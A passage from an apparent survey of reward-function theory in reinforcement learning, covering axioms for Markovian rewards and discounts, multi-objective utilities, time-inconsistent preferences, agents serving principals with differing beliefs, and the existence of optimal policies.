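In words, putting t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t). We can see this by taking expected utilities, dividing by q and rearranging:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)(u(A) − u(B)).

If γ(t) = 1, the mixing probabilities are equal. A person with an equal chance of getting A or B must then be indifferent to which one t would delay, even if A is far better than B.

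Setting B to the empty history gives u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A). A Markovian reward with discount γ(t) therefore represents preferences exactly when they satisfy this axiom and the four expected-utility axioms. The discount is constant only if the axiom holds with the same value of γ for every transition. A discount of 0 can mark the end of an episode.

Bowling and colleagues also give an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount from preferences. To measure the discount, it compares a transition t with the same transition twice in a row, which has utility r(t) + γ(t)r(t). If one good year has a utility of 10 and two in a row have a utility of 19, the second adds 9, so the discount is 0.9.

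Given the expected-utility axioms, this axiom is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) = 1 for every transition, and to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any positive number. Bowling and colleagues state the second result for γ(t) = 0 as well, but the equivalence fails there. All futures would be equally good after a transition with γ(t) = 0, and memorylessness would then make them equally good without that transition.

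*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) reviews this work by comparing reward functions to expressions in a language and preferences to their meanings. Two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same preferences, and the axioms identify the meanings that Markovian rewards can express. Bowling and colleagues discuss a goal that such rewards cannot express. Two states offer the same two actions, and a policy is acceptable only if it takes a different action in each. The better action in the second state then depends on what the agent did in the first, which violates temporal γ-indifference.

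This example comes from a 2021 paper by Abel and others. In their summary of that paper, Abel and Ho state that every finite process has some set of acceptable policies that no Markovian reward can separate from the rest. This claim is too strong, because in a process with one state the designer can reward the acceptable actions.

### Preferences over policies

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to defining preferences over runs. Suppose a driver takes a mountain road in fog and arrives early. We could judge the run by the early arrival or by the risk of an accident. To judge the risk, we would need to know how the driver would have reacted to an oncoming truck, which the run doesn't show.

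Pitis instead defines preferences over prospects. A prospect is a state together with a policy to follow from there, so it includes what the agent would do in every situation that might arise.

The objection is stronger against rankings of single runs than against the other two approaches, which compare lotteries over runs, because the lottery produced by the driver's policy includes the accident with its proper probability. Pitis acknowledges that preferences over prospects are difficult to express in practice. An agent only chooses between prospects that start in its current state, but the theory also needs comparisons between prospects that start in different states. Pitis justifies these by imagining a designer who must choose without knowing which state the agent will start in.

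Pitis assumes that preferences over prospects do not depend on the time or on earlier history, and adds three axioms to the usual four. One requires indifference between policies that produce identical processes. Another, dynamic consistency, concerns plans that start with the same action a. A person must prefer "a, then policy Π" to "a, then policy Ω" exactly when they prefer Π to Ω after taking a but before learning the next state. The argument about affine maps then gives

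V(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a)·E[V(s′, Π)],

where V is the utility of a prospect, R is the reward and s′ is the next state. The last axiom, horizon continuity, requires the distant future to matter less and less. If the agent follows a policy for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of never switching as n grows. The discount γ(s,a) can still be greater than 1 for some actions.

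An example shows why Pitis lets the discount vary. An agent walks forever along a cliff with three parallel paths. It can jump down one level at a time but cannot climb back up. Staying forever on the low path has a utility of 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. From the middle path, jumping down immediately has a utility of 80, or 70 if the agent waits one step first. From the high path, jumping down twice in a row has a utility of 70, or 60 if the agent waits one step first.

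With a constant discount γ, a step along the middle path must give a reward of 70 − 80γ, and a step along the high path 60 − 70γ. Dividing each reward by 1 − γ gives the utility of staying on that path forever. For any γ, this utility is 10 points lower for the high path than for the middle path, although it should be 50 points higher. The utilities are consistent if the discount can vary. For example, a middle step can have a reward of 0 and a discount of 0.875, and a high step a reward of 25 and a discount of 0.5.

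Pitis also proves that for any constant γ below 1, some reward function gives the optimal policy the correct utility in every state. That reward function may still rank suboptimal policies incorrectly, as it does for the two paths above. This matters because learning algorithms often stop at a suboptimal policy, as Skalse and Abate noted.

Earlier work in economics concluded that the discount cannot be greater than 1, because repeating a transition with a larger discount would produce unlimited utilities. Pitis replies that the repetition may be impossible. A chess player cannot keep repeating an opening move, so there is no reason to require a utility for that sequence.

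The table compares the three approaches. Each adds its conditions to the expected-utility axioms.

| Source | What people compare | Added conditions | Discount | Treatment of endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Lotteries over finite runs of a given process | Memorylessness, or the stronger additivity | Any positive m(t), or 1 under additivity | Assumes that utilities converge |
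| Pitis (2019) | Lotteries over pairs of a state and a policy | Independence of time and history, plus three axioms | Positive γ(s,a), which may be greater than 1 | Horizon continuity |
| Bowling and colleagues | Lotteries over finite histories in any environment | Temporal γ-indifference | A chosen function γ(t) from 0 to 1 | One policy is at least as good if its first n steps are at least as good for all large enough n |

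All three approaches use continuity to derive a single number as the reward. Without continuity, similar theorems can give vectors of rewards instead.

Applying independence to policies also conflicts with the usual algorithms for softmax policies, which many agents use. A softmax policy chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β controls how strongly the agent favours better actions. The algorithms add a bonus for randomness, equal to the policy's entropy divided by β. If two actions each have a value of 10 and β = 1, the state has a value of about 10.69, whereas independence would give it the average value, 10.

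*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) resolves the conflict by applying independence only to chance events in the environment, not to the agent's own choices. The equation for V still holds for deterministic policies, and Pitis extends it to states where the agent chooses at random. Further axioms determine the softmax policy and the bonus, and Pitis interprets the bonus as the value of being able to choose. One axiom requires that the relative probability of two actions not depend on which other actions are available. Another requires that an action's probability depend only on how much value the agent would lose without it. The remaining axioms require that better actions be more likely and that better options never lower a state's value.

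Pitis calls the axiom about lost value a strong assumption. The axiom about relative probabilities is doubtful when actions are near-duplicates. Under this axiom, a language model choosing among ten paraphrases of one answer and one different answer, all equally good, picks a paraphrase about 91% of the time.

### Memoryless utilities of the return vector

With several objectives, we can now ask which utility functions of the return vector G satisfy memorylessness. Take γ = 1 first, so G is a plain sum. Suppose that u is continuous, that u(0) = 0, that the person isn't indifferent between everything, and that any return vector is possible both early and late in a run. If the agent first earns g and later earns x, memorylessness gives

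u(g + x) = u(g) + m(g)u(x).

The total is the same if the agent earns x first, so we can swap g and x on the right-hand side. Equating the two versions gives

(m(g) − 1)u(x) = (m(x) − 1)u(g).

If m is always 1, then u(g + x) = u(g) + u(x). The only continuous functions with this property are weighted sums, so u(G) = w·G.

If m(g) is not 1 for some g, the equation implies that u(x) = c(m(x) − 1) for some constant c. Substituting this into the first equation gives m(g + x) = m(g)m(x). The only positive continuous functions with this property are exponentials, so

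u(G) = c(e^(λ·G) − 1),

where λ is a vector with one number per objective.

If the person wants more of every objective, the exponential solutions are, up to a positive factor, 1 − e^(−w·G), which is risk-averse, and e^(w·G) − 1, which is risk-seeking, where the weights w are positive. In every case, utility depends on the objectives only through one weighted sum, so the person must trade them off at fixed rates and can choose only an attitude to risk about the sum. Memorylessness therefore excludes the alloy maker, the patient whose utility is the product of effectiveness and comfort, and anyone who needs ten units of one objective.

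Discounting also rules out the exponential solutions. If the first step earns nothing, memorylessness requires u(γx) to be a fixed multiple of u(x), which isn't true of exponentials. With γ below 1, only the weighted sum remains, and only if all objectives share the same discount factor.

This result agrees with work on dynamic programming, which finds a policy by working backwards from later values to earlier ones. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* cites a finding by Marthe and colleagues that, for a single undiscounted reward, dynamic programming can optimise only exponential utilities unless the agent tracks past rewards. The weighted sum is the limiting case as the exponent shrinks. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that exponential utilities lose this advantage under discounting. A method from 1987 still optimises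 them by changing the exponent at each step, but the resulting policy depends on time.

A memoryless user can still have non-linear preferences if they apply to each step separately. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, call this criterion returns of scalarised rewards. It maximises the expected value of

u(r₀) + γu(r₁) + γ²u(r₂) + …

This satisfies temporal γ-indifference with a constant discount, but it is generally not a function of G. The paper's example is a car that hits things. The risk of injury rises non-linearly with the force of an impact, but many gentle bumps do not add up to one severe crash.

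Other harms accumulate. Mertens and colleagues describe a company in which three employees share three tasks that involve toxic substances. If the most skilled employee always does the most toxic task and the least skilled always does the least toxic one, the three employees' daily doses are 17.5, 10 and 8, ignoring random variation. The curve for daily harm is steepest at a dose of 25, so no single day looks alarming. But over 30 days the employee with the highest dose receives 525, and the curve for monthly harm is steepest at 400. A reward that depends only on the day's doses cannot capture the monthly harm. Mertens and colleagues argue that a responsible employer should consider daily harm, monthly harm and long-term averages, and that existing methods do not optimise for all of these at once.

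### Adding past earnings to the state

When utility is the smaller of two total rewards, the best action can depend on past rewards, as in the example from Roijers and colleagues. Vamplew and Foale (2026) use the same utility function in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* to show what an agent loses by ignoring past rewards. The agent first receives (4,0) or (0,4) with equal probability and reaches the same state either way. It then chooses between (4,0) and (0,4).

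Considered alone, the two choices are equally good, because both have a utility of 0. But the agent should always choose the reward it did not receive first. An agent that remembers its first reward therefore always gets a utility of 4. A policy that depends only on the state picks the wrong action half the time, even if it randomises, so it averages 2.

The standard solution is to add the accumulated return to the state. Two histories then end in the same state only if they also have the same past earnings, so memorylessness no longer conflicts with u. For γ = 1, we can define a new reward as the change in utility at each step:

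u(g + r) − u(g),

where g is the total so far and r is the new reward vector. In the example, the first reward raises the smaller total from 0 to 0, so the new reward is 0. The right second action raises it to 4 and earns 4, while the wrong one earns 0. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, and ordinary dynamic programming works again. The construction also satisfies path-obliviousness, with u(g) as the potential.

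Under this solution, whether preferences are memoryless depends partly on how the designer describes the state. If the state contained the entire history, any preferences over runs that satisfy the expected-utility axioms would be memoryless. Pitis (2019) describes a more compact construction that merges two histories if they end in the same state and lead to the same preferences about what to do next, though the number of merged states may still be infinite. When u depends only on G, the accumulated return is a convenient summary of the history, but adding it to the state enlarges the problem. If each of two totals can take 100 values, one original state becomes 10,000.

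When rewards are discounted, the agent may need to know the time as well as the total so far, but Vamplew and Foale add only the discounted total to the state. Suppose the alloy maker has accumulated (4,0) and must choose between (0,8) and (3,6). If new rewards count in full, the totals are (4,8) and (7,6), and the second choice is better. If enough time has passed that new rewards count for half, the totals are (4,4) and (5.5,3), and the first choice is better.

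*Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* handles this by tracking a quantity called stock. After each reward, the agent adds it to the stock and divides the result by γ:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ + rₜ₊₁)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps past earnings on the same scale as future ones. At any time t, the stock plus the discounted return still to come equals γ^(−t) times the sum of the initial stock and the return of the whole run.

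If a process ends after a fixed number of steps and γ = 1, dynamic programming with stock can optimise any expected utility. With γ below 1, the method also requires that multiplying all outcomes by γ never reverses a preference. The alloy maker meets this condition, because multiplying both amounts by γ also multiplies the smaller one by γ. The utility 1 − e^(−w·G) does not, but the method can still work in a process of fixed length if the agent also tracks the time. For endless discounted processes, the guarantee further requires that small changes in outcomes cause at most proportionally small changes in utility. This holds for the alloy maker but not for a user with a sharp threshold. It is not known whether this last condition is necessary.

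The initial stock can also specify a target. The researchers trained a single agent to play the video game Pong and used the stock to set its target final score. The agent achieved various scores within a range.

Vamplew and Foale point out that an agent that tracks its past rewards must keep observing them for as long as it operates, a practical problem that earlier work had overlooked. An agent with an ordinary Markovian reward doesn't need the reward after training, because its policy depends only on the state. Observing rewards after training is easy in a video game but harder for a robot whose training rewards come from thermal cameras or motion sensors in a laboratory. The agent can do without these observations in some cases, such as in fully deterministic environments, where its past actions determine its rewards.

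Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions after deployment. In their example, the model would predict the average first reward, (2,2), which doesn't help the agent choose its second action. If a different first action led to a total of (3,3) for certain, the agent should take it, because 3 is better than an average of 2. If the agent could see the actual rewards, the original route would be better, because it would always yield 4. Vamplew and Foale therefore recommend using the predicted rewards during training as well, so that the agent learns the policy that is best when it can't see the actual rewards.

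## Objectives with different discount factors or beliefs

So far, we have assumed that all objectives share one discount factor and that everyone uses the same probabilities. But a company's quarterly profit and its reputation matter over different periods, and the co-owners of a robot may disagree about what it will encounter. If either assumption fails, axioms that each seem reasonable can together rule out fixed weights.

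### The procrastinator

In 2023, Pitis demonstrated the problem with discount factors using an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 on the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 on the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two returns with equal weights.

| Plan | Play return | Work return | Total |
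|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But if the agent makes a new plan tomorrow with the same weights, it gets the same table and plays again. It does this every day, so it always plays, which is the worst of the four plans.

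Today's choice doesn't affect what the agent can do later, so each morning it compares 0.5 for playing with 0.3 for working and chooses to play. A day earlier, the same options are worth 0.25 and 0.27 to the agent, so it prefers working.

Groups of people can reverse their decisions in the same way, even if each member is consistent. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, describe a couple with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8 who share everything and add up their utilities. They prefer 10 units today to 15 tomorrow, because the total utilities are 20 and 19.5. If both options are delayed by a day, they prefer the 15 units, because the totals are 13 for the 10 units and 13.35 for the 15.

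### The impossibility theorem

Pitis assumes that the preferences for each objective satisfy the expected-utility axioms and dynamic consistency, so that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans matches tomorrow's. The overall preference must satisfy the same axioms as well as Pareto indifference, and it must meet two further conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: an overall preference exists for every combination of preferences that the objectives might have.
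- Sensitivity: a change in the preferences for any one objective can change the overall preference.

By the theorem, no overall preference can meet all of these requirements if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mix of the other two.

The proof combines two earlier results. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant. By the generalised Bellman equation, putting the same action in front of two plans multiplies the difference in their values by a discount factor. This factor is γᵢ for objective i and γ_Σ for the overall value.

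Take two plans for tomorrow that are equally good for objective 1 but differ in value by d for objective 2. Their overall values differ by w₂d. Now put today's action in front of both plans. If we discount objective 2 first and then apply its weight, the overall difference becomes w₂γ₂d. If we apply the weight first and then the overall discount, it becomes γ_Σw₂d. The two answers must agree, so

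w₂γ₂ = w₂γ_Σ.

With the objectives swapped, the same argument gives w₁γ₁ = w₁γ_Σ. Sensitivity implies that neither weight is zero, so both objectives must have the discount γ_Σ. This contradicts the unrestricted domain, which includes objectives with different discounts.

The procrastinator example illustrates the conflict. Suppose one plan is to work on the first day with probability 0.9, play that day otherwise, and play every day after. Another is to play on the first day, work on the second, and play every day after that. Both plans have a work return of 0.27, but their play returns are 0.55 and 0.75. Delaying both plans by a day halves the difference in their play returns, so the overall discount would have to be 0.5.

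Next, consider two other plans. In the first, a fair coin decides between work and play on the first day, and every later day is work. In the second, the first day is work, the second is play, and every later day is work. Both plans have a play return of 0.25, but their work returns are 2.85 and 2.73. Delaying both plans by a day multiplies this difference by 0.9, so the overall discount would also have to be 0.9.

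Dropping sensitivity lets one objective determine the overall preference. Restricting the domain to objectives with equal discounts also removes the conflict, and Pitis notes that earlier work on merging decision processes assumed this restriction. Giving up dynamic consistency allows the procrastinator's behavior again. Pitis instead gives up an implicit assumption that the overall preference does not depend on what happened before the current state.

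### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis's second theorem states that the conflict disappears if the weights change with history. After the agent takes action a in state s, each objective's new weight is

wᵢ(next) = wᵢ·γᵢ(s,a),

up to a common factor. After one day, the procrastinator's weights are therefore 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work.

| Plan from the second day on | Value with the original weights | Value with the new weights |
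|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Always work | 3.00 | 2.70 |
| Play once more, then always work | 3.20 | 2.68 |

With the new weights, the agent carries out its original plan. The values 2.70 and 2.68 are the totals from the first day, 3.20 and 3.18, minus the 0.5 the agent has already earned.

Millner and Heal (2016) had already derived this rule for groups of people in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*. They show that it involves a trade-off between three properties. Preferences are time consistent if the best plan today remains the best tomorrow, time invariant if the ranking of future plans is the same on every date, and stationary if, on a given date, delaying two plans by the same step never changes their order. Any two of these properties imply the third. Preferences based on a weighted sum of returns with different discount factors aren't stationary, so they can't be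 both time consistent and time invariant. The procrastinator keeps changing its plans because its preferences are time invariant. Pitis's agent gives up time invariance, changing its weights over time so that it can keep to its plan.

Jackson and Yariv prove that any Pareto-efficient way of combining different time preferences is time inconsistent unless one person dictates. In their laboratory experiments, three quarters of the people who chose on behalf of others favoured the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal reply that the theorem tacitly assumes time invariance. They add that the subjects made only one-off choices, which can show a failure of stationarity but not whether someone would later abandon a plan.

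Millner and Heal's analysis also makes the changing weights easier to understand, because they are equivalent to fixed weights on returns that the agent always discounts from the first day. The agent behaves exactly as if it had chosen its whole policy on that day by maximising w·V, with each objective discounted at its own rate, and then followed it. Fixed weights lead to time-inconsistent choices only when the agent restarts the discounting at each new decision.

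A stationary policy is generally not optimal for such an agent. If the procrastinator plays with probability q every day, its total is 3 − 2q, so the best stationary policy is worth 3.00, while a policy that depends on the date achieves 3.20. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that near-optimal stationary policies may not exist for sums of this kind, even with finitely many states and actions.

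### One extra number per objective

To make the best policy stationary again, Pitis adds a factor yᵢ to the state for each objective i. The factor starts at 1, and each action multiplies it by γᵢ/γ_Σ, so the current weight of objective i is yᵢwᵢ. This requires much less memory than storing the whole history. If the discounts are constant, the agent needs only the time step, and *Mixed Criteria* by Feinberg and Shwartz adds it to the state to reduce the problem to a standard one.

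If γ_Σ is 0.9, the factor for work stays at 1, while the factor for play falls by four ninths of its value each day. Playing therefore earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.28 on the second, while working always earns 0.3. An ordinary agent with these rewards and a discount factor of 0.9 plays once and then works. The combined reward depends on how much time has passed, so it is not Markovian, even though both original rewards are.

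The theorem doesn't determine γ_Σ. Pitis suggests several options, including using the highest individual discount and making the weights add up to 1 at each step, but treats the choice as an open question about values. Under the current rule, the choice rescales all the weights together, so it can't affect behaviour, but it does affect how strongly the agent prefers one plan to another at different points in its history.

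Keeping track of time can also help in practice. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) studies a single reward whose discounting need not follow one constant factor. Its agent learned return distributions for ten discount factors and accounted for how the best policy changes over time. In 36 of 50 Atari games, it outperformed an agent that learned the same distributions but acted only on the largest discount factor, with a median improvement of 17%. These results use the clipped rewards from training, not the games' own scores.

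### Whether the first day should decide

After ten days, the factor for play is about 0.003, so the procrastinator will practically never want to play again. Someone who uses the agent on day 100 may enjoy play as much as the person who set it up, but the weights still reflect the first day's preferences, because dynamic consistency requires all later choices to follow them.

Treating each day as a separate person with a positive weight doesn't help much. Infinitely many positive weights can have a finite sum only if the later ones become tiny, so if utilities are bounded, the utilities of finitely many early days effectively determine the choice. The agent could instead choose the stationary policy that is best for a typical day, which is always to work. But then the first person loses 0.2 and nobody gains, since playing on the first day doesn't harm the people who decide later.

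Millner and Heal give an example that supports keeping to the plan chosen on the first day. The twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and spends most of her share in ten years, while Bertha saves. A planner with time-invariant preferences would then divide the remaining money equally again, giving some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would probably find this unfair, because the date of the inheritance is a natural starting point.

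Their other example is a country that discovers oil. Each generation decides how much to extract, and there is little reason to expect it to follow weights chosen by an earlier one. Millner and Heal therefore think time invariance more plausibly describes what people will do here, though they don't claim that it is right. The case for dynamic consistency seems strongest when the agent serves the same people throughout.

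Pitis proposes two compromises. In the simpler one, the agent resets its factors every N steps, so the procrastinator would play once every N days. The other, called historical discounting, gradually forgets old preferences. At each step, the factor becomes

yᵢ(next) = η·yᵢ·γᵢ/γ_Σ + (1 − η)·wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight that the current decision-maker would choose afresh, and yᵢ now serves as the weight itself. With η = 1, the first day decides everything, and with η = 0, each day decides for itself.

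For the procrastinator with γ_Σ = 0.9, the agent plays once and then works if η is above 0.9, plays for longer before working if η is between 0.6 and 0.9, and plays forever if η is below 0.6. The choice of γ_Σ now matters because the formula adds old weights to new ones. When η = 0.65, the agent plays for three days and then works if γ_Σ is 0.9, but plays forever if γ_Σ is 1.

Pitis also tests the method on preferences that change. Over the first ten days, the play objective gradually gives way to one with a discount factor of 0.9 that rewards play only after a long enough break.

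| η | What the agent does | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | Plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With η = 0.9, the first day's decision-maker gets 97% of the best possible value, and the agent still adapts to the new preferences. This works because the first day's decision-maker cares little about the distant future. A more patient decision-maker would have to give up more.

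### People with different beliefs

If we treat discount factors as probabilities that the process continues, the procrastinator's objectives behave like two people who disagree about how likely tomorrow is to come. One gives it a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.9. When tomorrow comes, Pitis's rule multiplies each person's weight by their probability.

The same rule applies to any observation that people predict differently. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives it for an agent that acts for two people, called its principals, who have different utility functions and beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates it with a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is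 90% sure it will be green.

If the robot always halves the cake, Alice and Bob each expect a utility of 20. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

No fixed weights produce the bet. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r. Once the robot has seen the cake, the colour has no effect on anyone's utility. The robot therefore gives Bob everything if r is below 1/3, halves the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice everything if r is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two divisions tie, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but one person would still expect at most 20.

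Here, a policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it when each principal judges by their own beliefs. Critch proves that, after a series of observations o, such a policy chooses the action that maximises

w₁·P₁(o)·E₁[u₁ | o] + w₂·P₂(o)·E₂[u₂ | o]

for some starting weights w₁ and w₂. Here Pⱼ(o) is the probability that person j gave to those observations, given the agent's actions, and Eⱼ is an expectation under person j's beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes them to 0.9 and 0.1, so Alice gets all of it. If they had been only 60% sure of their colours, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4, and the robot would have halved the cake.

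The proof starts from the fact that the agent can choose at random between policies, so the achievable pairs of expected utilities form a convex set. Every Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximises w₁E₁[u₁] + w₂E₂[u₂] for some weights that add up to 1. The same policy is optimal in an imaginary problem where a coin lands on Alice's side with probability w₁. If it does, the world works as Alice believes and the agent receives Alice's utility. Otherwise, the world works as Bob believes and the agent receives Bob's. The agent uses its observations o to infer how the coin landed. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each side is proportional to wⱼ·Pⱼ(o), which gives the changing weights.

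If the principals have the same beliefs, P₁(o) and P₂(o) are equal and cancel out, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem. The effect of even a small difference in beliefs can build up over many observations. Suppose Alice gives each of ten observations a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives each 0.5. Alice's weight relative to Bob's then grows by a factor of 1.2 with each observation, or about 6.2 after all ten.

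Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested such an agent on a simulated frozen lake. One principal wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move failed with probability 0.2. When every move succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight moves. By then, the second principal's relative weight had fallen to 0.8⁸, or about 17%, of its starting value. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed, and the first principal's weight dropped permanently to zero.

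Desai and colleagues also estimated how the losing principal would judge the agent's prospects as the agent acted. The second principal's expected reward fell sharply once the agent turned, and the first principal's chances disappeared after a single slip. Both principals would have accepted the policy at the start, but the loser may later want to end the cooperation.

### Bets that nobody should want

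The method requires each principal to state their beliefs precisely, but a principal can gain by lying. In the cake example, suppose Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, Bob thinks red has a probability of 30%, and their starting weights are equal. If Alice is honest, she gets the whole cake when it is red and nothing when it is green, so her expected utility is 0.9 × 30 = 27. If she claims to be only 62% sure, her weight is still high enough to get all of a red cake, and she now gets half of a green one, which raises her expected utility to 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29. This contradicts one referee of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, who thought that principals would have no reason to lie because accurate predictions earn them more weight.

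Another referee doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours somebody else.

Pitis's more basic objection is that the bet is wasteful when the agent knows better than its principals. Alice and Bob expect a combined utility of 54 from the bet, but the winner gets 30 and the loser gets 0, while halving the cake gives them 20 each. If the robot knows that red and green are equally likely, it knows that the bet gives each of them an expected utility of only 15. Alice and Bob both prefer the bet only because they disagree about the cake's color. No single probability of red makes the bet better than halving for both, because Alice needs it to be above 2/3 and Bob needs it to be below 1/3.

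Pitis therefore suggests evaluating everyone's utility with one set of probabilities, such as the agent's own, which restores Harsanyi's fixed weights. The agent would then serve the preferences its principals would have if they shared its information, rather than the ones they express. This is reasonable if they trust its judgement, but if they don't, they may refuse to share an agent at all. Critch studied these policies to make sharing more attractive, out of concern that countries unable to agree on a joint AI system would race to build separate ones. Critch and Russell suggest that future methods should help principals exchange information first, so that they bet only on the disagreements that remain.

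Pitis asks whether a similar remedy could work for time, with one "objective" discount factor replacing everyone's own. That would also restore fixed weights, but it is harder to justify. Evidence about cakes can show that Alice or Bob is wrong about the colour, but not how much tomorrow's play should count today.

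## Existence of optimal policies and of utility functions

A utility function identifies a solution only if some policy maximises it, so the undominated set contains no solution for a user whose utility function has no optimal policy. Some utility functions have no optimal policy, and some preferences have no utility function. Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez (2024), in *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that researchers in the field assume otherwise. They studied both existence questions under SER, and Rodriguez-Soto extended the analysis to ESR in 2026.

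### Optimality at one state and at all states

A policy is optimal at a state s if no other policy has a higher score, under SER or ESR, for runs that start in s. It is optimal at all states if this holds for every s.

With a single reward, a finite discounted Markov decision process always has a policy that is optimal at all states. Algorithms for several objectives usually optimize only the value from the starting state, or the average value if the starting state is random. Rodriguez-Soto shows that optimizing this average is still optimality at one state, because we can add a state from which the process moves to each starting state with the probability of starting there.

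The all-states version is more demanding. It applies u afresh at every state, counting only the rewards still to come.

### Existence under SER

Suppose a mine owner has only sites a and b, which yield (1,0) and (0,1). The owner cares more about the second mineral, but a client pays a bonus if the average yield of the first is above zero. The utility function is

u(x,y) = x/2 + y + 1{x > 0},

where the last term is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. This function, which comes from Rodriguez-Soto, is strictly increasing. A policy that chooses a with probability p has the value vector (p, 1 − p). If p is positive, its utility is

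p/2 + (1 − p) + 1 = 2 − p/2.

Lowering p raises the utility as long as p stays positive. The utility is 1.95 at p = 0.1 and 1.995 at p = 0.01. But at p = 0 the owner loses the bonus, and the utility drops to 1. The owner can bring the utility as close to 2 as they like but never reach it, so no policy is optimal.

All of these policies are on the Pareto front, so each is optimal for some strictly increasing utility function. But a strictly increasing utility function need not have an optimal policy. The practical loss is small if the owner accepts a nearly optimal policy. An algorithm that kept lowering p could still end with a bad policy if rounding eventually turned p into zero.

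The 2024 paper used a different function for the same purpose, 1/|x − y|, with a value of 0 when x = y. This is a weaker example because the function is strictly increasing only in the sense that none of the available value vectors dominates another. In general, increasing an objective can lower the function's value, which is 1 at (1,0) but 0.5 at (2,0).

Both functions are discontinuous. If u is continuous, a finite process has an optimal policy at any given state. For every policy, some stationary policy has the same value vector from that state, so we need to consider only stationary ones. Their value vectors fill a shape with finitely many corners, each of which is the value vector of a deterministic policy. Because the shape is bounded and includes its boundary, a continuous u reaches its maximum on it. The optimal policy may have to randomise, as in the alloy maker's coin toss.

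Continuity of u does not guarantee a policy that is optimal at every state, even if u is also smooth and strictly increasing. In an example from Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the agent first receives (1,0) and then reaches a second state, where it chooses between (2,20) and (3,1). With no discounting and u(x, y) = √(x² + 1) + y/20, choosing (3,1) gives higher utility than (2,20) from the first state (4.17 against 4.16) but lower utility from the second (3.21 against 3.24). Randomizing doesn't help, because u is convex and a mix never scores higher than the better of the two choices. So no policy that depends only on the current state is optimal at both states.

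They use the same process to show that the Tchebycheff function may have no deterministic policy that is optimal at both states. They set the ideal point to (3.5,20), the weights to 1 and 1/19, and ε to 0. Allowing random choices doesn't remove the conflict. From the first state, the agent should choose (2,20) with probability 0.75, but from the second, with probability 0.25.

One family of functions avoids the problem under SER:

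u(v) = h(w·v + b),

where h is strictly increasing. Since h preserves order, u ranks policies by w·V. A single reward, w·r, produces the same ranking, so some deterministic stationary policy is optimal at all states. These are also the only rankings left to somebody who judges policies by V and accepts the four expected-utility axioms.

The guarantee doesn't require h to be strictly increasing. If h is flat in places, the policy with the highest w·V still has the highest utility, so the guarantee also covers a user who only wants a weighted sum to reach some threshold.

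Strictness matters for a second theorem, that a policy optimal at the start is also optimal at later states. Rodriguez-Soto claims this for every state the agent could reach, but the proof covers only the states the policy visits. An optimal policy may choose badly in states it never visits, just as a driver who takes the best road at a junction may have no sensible plan for the other road.

### Existence under ESR

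Under ESR, even fewer functions guarantee a policy that is optimal at all states. For example, u(x,y) = x² + y² gives no such policy when the agent again receives (1,0) first but now chooses between (0,6) and (4,4) in the second state.

| Choice in the second state | Return from the first state | Utility | Return from the second state | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,6) | (1,6) | 37 | (0,6) | 36 |
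| (4,4) | (5,4) | 41 | (4,4) | 32 |

The best choice is (4,4) from the first state and (0,6) from the second. Under ESR, randomising doesn't help.

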